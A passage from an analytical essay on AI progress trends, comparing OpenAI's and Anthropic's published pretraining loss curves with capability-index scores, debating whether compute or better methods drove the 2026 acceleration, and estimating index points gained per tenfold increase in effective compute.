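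The size of the acceleration depends on where the new trend starts. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) if the trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.28) if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. The larger factor depends almost entirely on Mythos. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that Mythos was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. If so, Anthropic might not be able to repeat the jump.

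Anthropic's next release fits that explanation. The company placed Claude Opus 4.7 only about one point above the trend of its earlier models, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos. If better methods alone had caused Mythos's jump, they should have lifted Opus 4.7 too, unless Anthropic had not yet applied them to the Opus line.

Mythos looks less exceptional next to other companies' models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos is "not actually far off trend" on the public index. He also credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models.

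The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* how Mythos could break Anthropic's trend without breaking the industry's. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, which let it catch up and take the lead. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI.

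That account fits the public index, but it does not rule out an extra gain from Mythos's size. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR graph of Anthropic's index scores and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. There are too few models to tell whether the change was a one-off jump, a steeper slope, or both.

We also don't know how large the scale-up was. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication Machine Heart (机器之心). Mythos could be an exception, since he said only "most". If it was not, its training compute was at most about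 three times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a third of the outside estimate for GPT-4.5. Mythos may therefore have had many more parameters than earlier Claude models without using ten times the training compute.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured the loss on its own held-out code, as it had for its GPT-4 prediction. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the code as a fixed snapshot. Staff had relied on this code for years because they knew it was not on the internet. Lockwood quotes their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

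The table gives the losses of some of these models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, published in December.

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
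| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not given |

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5's loss was well below both, and OpenAI's next model to reach about the same level was GPT-5.5, in 2026. The tenfold increase in compute therefore improved pretraining, but the improvement was small in absolute terms. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.876 raises the probability of a typical correct token from 40.3% to 41.6%.

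Pachocki links points on the curve to abilities. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason productively in steps, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. Below 0.80, models made major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and "groundbreaking results" began once it switched to a model at about 0.76.

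He also says that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss before training finished, but nobody had a formula for predicting what problems a model with a loss of 0.76 could solve. Researchers located these levels only after a model had passed them, as with the thresholds that Du and colleagues found on exam questions.

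Pachocki nevertheless expects, extrapolating from recent progress, that further transformative abilities will appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he does not know what they will be. Nobody could give this forecast a Brier score, because it includes no probability and no test for what counts as transformative, but it does help identify which models to examine closely next.

Those models could arrive soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis written with Tom Cunningham, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the new rate and in almost a year and a half at the old one. The new line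 is fitted to less than a year of models, so it is weak evidence that the faster rate will last.

### Could the curve be misleading?

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. A small test set affects the level of each loss more than the differences between them, because an unusually difficult file in the snapshot, for example, would raise every model's loss. But a small set may also represent only a few kinds of code, and a company that trains on more of that code will lower its loss without improving the model as much elsewhere. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 for a similar reason. Given their training data, their ability to predict code was a poor guide to their general ability.

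A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also distort the early part of the curve. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so the number of tokens matters:

loss per token = total loss on the text / number of tokens

Suppose a model has a total loss of 900 on a file of 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, its loss per token rises to 0.947. Such a change could have hidden some of the improvement from GPT-4 to later models. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

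Dividing the total loss by the file's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, would avoid the problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested this when he published the loss of the company's MAI-2 base model. Microsoft already used the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to use the same test set. MAI-2's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the two base models identical post-training would be a good test of Pachocki's theory. If it is right, they should then have similar abilities even though different companies trained them.

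Mowshowitz's most important objection is that almost everything about these models improved at the same time. The model at 0.76 was newer, so it probably also had better reinforcement learning, better tools and more computing power for each problem. Its low loss correlates with its success in mathematics, but this does not show that the loss caused the success. To isolate the effect of the base model, OpenAI would have to apply its latest post-training to an older base model and give it the same problems.

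Loss figures may also become less reliable if companies agree to limit them, as Pachocki proposes. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are subtler ones, such as switching to a training objective other than next-token prediction.

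### Anthropic's figures and Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it on its own as a limit, mainly because it does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, an omission that matters for forecasts too.

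For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks third on the index.

Anthropic's losses follow a similar pattern. They are much lower than OpenAI's, but the companies use different test data, so only the changes within each series are meaningful. The table is based on figures in Machine Heart's article.

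| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | Not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | Not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | Not given |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
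| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the index rose by 10.5 points while the loss did not change. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Post-training probably explains most of each gain.

Opus 5.5 had a lower loss than Mythos Preview within six months of the latter's release. If Opus 5.5 is the smaller model, as the order of Anthropic's product lines suggests, better data or methods more than made up for the difference in size.

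The figures also allow a rough check of Pachocki's conjecture that small reductions in loss bring larger leaps in intelligence near the lowest possible loss. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and the index rose by 27.4 points, or about 5.4 points for each 0.028. The same reduction in loss therefore came with about half the gain, even though post-training presumably improved as well. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because points on the index may not represent equal steps in ability and OpenAI may still be far from the lowest possible loss.

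METR's analysis found a similar mismatch between loss and capability. According to Machine Heart, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, but the Epoch Capabilities Index has not sped up comparably. In 2024 and 2025, the index rose quickly while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. A forecaster who knew the exact loss of the next base model would therefore still be unsure how capable the finished product would be.

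### How much of the gain came from compute?

OpenAI's graph plots loss against the date, so it doesn't show how loss changes with scale. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as proof that pretraining still works, but says he would love to see loss plotted against training compute. In a footnote to its post, OpenAI attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It does not say how much each contributed.

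gw (2026), an outside observer, notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research and then used computing power that had been growing in the meantime. That would produce a sudden bend in the curve even if research and compute had both grown steadily.

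GPT-4.5 provides a rough way to judge how much compute could have contributed. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 used about ten times more compute and lowered the loss by 0.034. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by another 0.115. If each tenfold increase lowered it by 0.034, compute alone would have had to grow by a factor of

10^(0.115 / 0.034) ≈ 2,400

Returns to compute normally diminish, so the true factor would be higher. OpenAI almost certainly did not increase its training compute that much in 21 months. If its compute grew fivefold a year, it would have increased by a factor of about 17, and better methods and data would account for the remaining factor of about 140.

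This calculation is sensitive to GPT-4's loss, though. If the change of tokenizer hid half of the improvement between the two older models, the true fall was about 0.07, and a 44-fold increase in compute would be enough. GPT-4.5 may also have been trained inefficiently, which would make the return to compute look too small. Compute probably explains a minority of the fall since GPT-4.5, but its share can't be estimated more precisely from these numbers.

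According to Machine Heart, Anthropic's Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in ability, and that a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run. Companies would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments and for producing training data.

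The statement is credible because Anthropic can see its own training runs, but the company also has an interest in making it, because it supports Anthropic's case for a lower regulatory threshold. Some American AI laws set that threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10²⁵.

A slide from Anthropic's investor presentation makes the same point less precisely, showing a "compute multiplier" for pretraining on code that rises from July 2024 to October 2026. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that a multiplier of four means training the same model with a quarter of the compute. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, reads the curve as faster than exponential and says the company could already retrain Mythos with a fraction of the original compute. But the vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as approximate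 and only illustrative. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reports that Omar Khattab of MIT called the graph empty of content for that reason, while a former Anthropic employee dismissed the footnote as standard legal wording.

METR had much better access for its November 2026 report on Anthropic. Its researchers saw internal benchmark scores, measures of algorithmic efficiency and records of training compute, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Mowshowitz quotes the main results. The scores of Anthropic's models on its index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explained most of the current acceleration, although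 other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of compute, but compute that keeps growing at the old rate still adds to progress. Suppose that Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year, half of them from more compute. At 1.9 times the old rate it gains 28.5 points a year, and compute still supplies 7.5 of them. Compute's share has fallen from a half to about a quarter, but without the growth in compute, progress would still be 7.5 points a year slower.

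Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published scores alone are consistent with other explanations, including nostalgebraist's, that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. METR's confidence about compute deserves more weight than an outside estimate because METR saw the training records. Readers still have to trust its judgement.

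*Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded that more compute had contributed even more than better algorithms to improving language models over the years it covered. Compute's share appears to have fallen since then. If so, the last two years are a poor guide to what compute alone can do, because it was not the main thing that changed.

### Index points per tenfold increase

Forecasters who want a number can still derive a rough one from trends. If better methods and more compute are interchangeable, the gain per tenfold increase is

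points per tenfold increase = points per year / log₁₀(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

Suppose scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise 15 points a year while compute grows fivefold and efficiency grows three- to sixfold. The product of compute and efficiency then grows 15- to 30-fold a year. Dividing 15 points by the base-10 logarithm of that growth, 1.18 to 1.48, gives an estimate of 10 to 13 points for each tenfold increase in the product.

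The 15 points are well supported. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year on the company's own index before their progress sped up. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) attributes the recent acceleration to reasoning models, so part of the 15 points comes from a change in post-training. Models without reasoning training gained only six points a year.

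Growth in efficiency is much less certain. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests 4.5 times a year counting reinforcement learning and other ways of improving practical performance, and somewhat less than three times counting only improvements in the loss. The range of three to six therefore covers more than pretraining methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 2 to 22 months, equivalent to efficiency growth of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

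The fivefold growth in compute for the industry's leading training runs is an assumption, and recent disclosures cast doubt on it. GPT-4.5 probably used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. If several of the best models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute used to reach the best score has grown more slowly than the largest compute budgets. The table shows how the estimate changes with the inputs.

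| Points a year | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 times | 3 times | 12.8 |
| 15 | 5 times | 6 times | 10.2 |
| 15 | 2 times | 3 times | 19.3 |
| 15 | 2 times | 6 times | 13.9 |
| 15 | 5 times | 17 times | 7.8 |
| 6 (models without reasoning) | 5 times | 3 times | 5.1 |

Slower growth in compute raises the estimate, because the same gain then comes from a smaller increase, and faster growth in efficiency lowers it. The row with 17 times uses the efficiency growth implied by the earlier calculation from GPT-4.5's loss. The last row is closest to a tenfold increase in pretraining with no progress in reasoning, but companies have probably put less effort into such models since 2024, so 5.1 may be too low.

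The formula also assumes that methods and compute are interchangeable. But a company might need a larger model before some new method works, or it might find methods that help only with mathematics and code. And the formula assumes that the return to compute stays constant as models grow. The index has risen steadily with time, but this would also happen if that return were falling while methods improved faster.

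Points on the index may not be equal steps either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares them to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. It adds that the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon could be an artefact common to both measures. If so, the 15 points a year would partly reflect which benchmarks researchers chose to build.

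GPT-4.5 offers a partly independent check. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, and neither model had reasoning training. GPT-4o's training compute is unknown, but its loss was almost the same as GPT-4's, and GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute. If compute caused the whole difference, ten times more compute added 10 points, which is at the bottom of the estimated range. Allowing for a fourfold gain in training efficiency, as in the earlier example, lowers that estimate to about 6 points. The two indices use different benchmarks, but o1's scores on them are nearly identical, at 142.5 on Anthropic's and 142.7 on Epoch AI's.

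For comparison, o3, released in April 2025, scores 10.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index than o1-mini, released in September 2024. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 10 to 13 points would let a model complete tasks about four to six times as long. At 15 points a year, the industry would make the same gain in eight to ten months through its usual mix of compute, methods and post-training.
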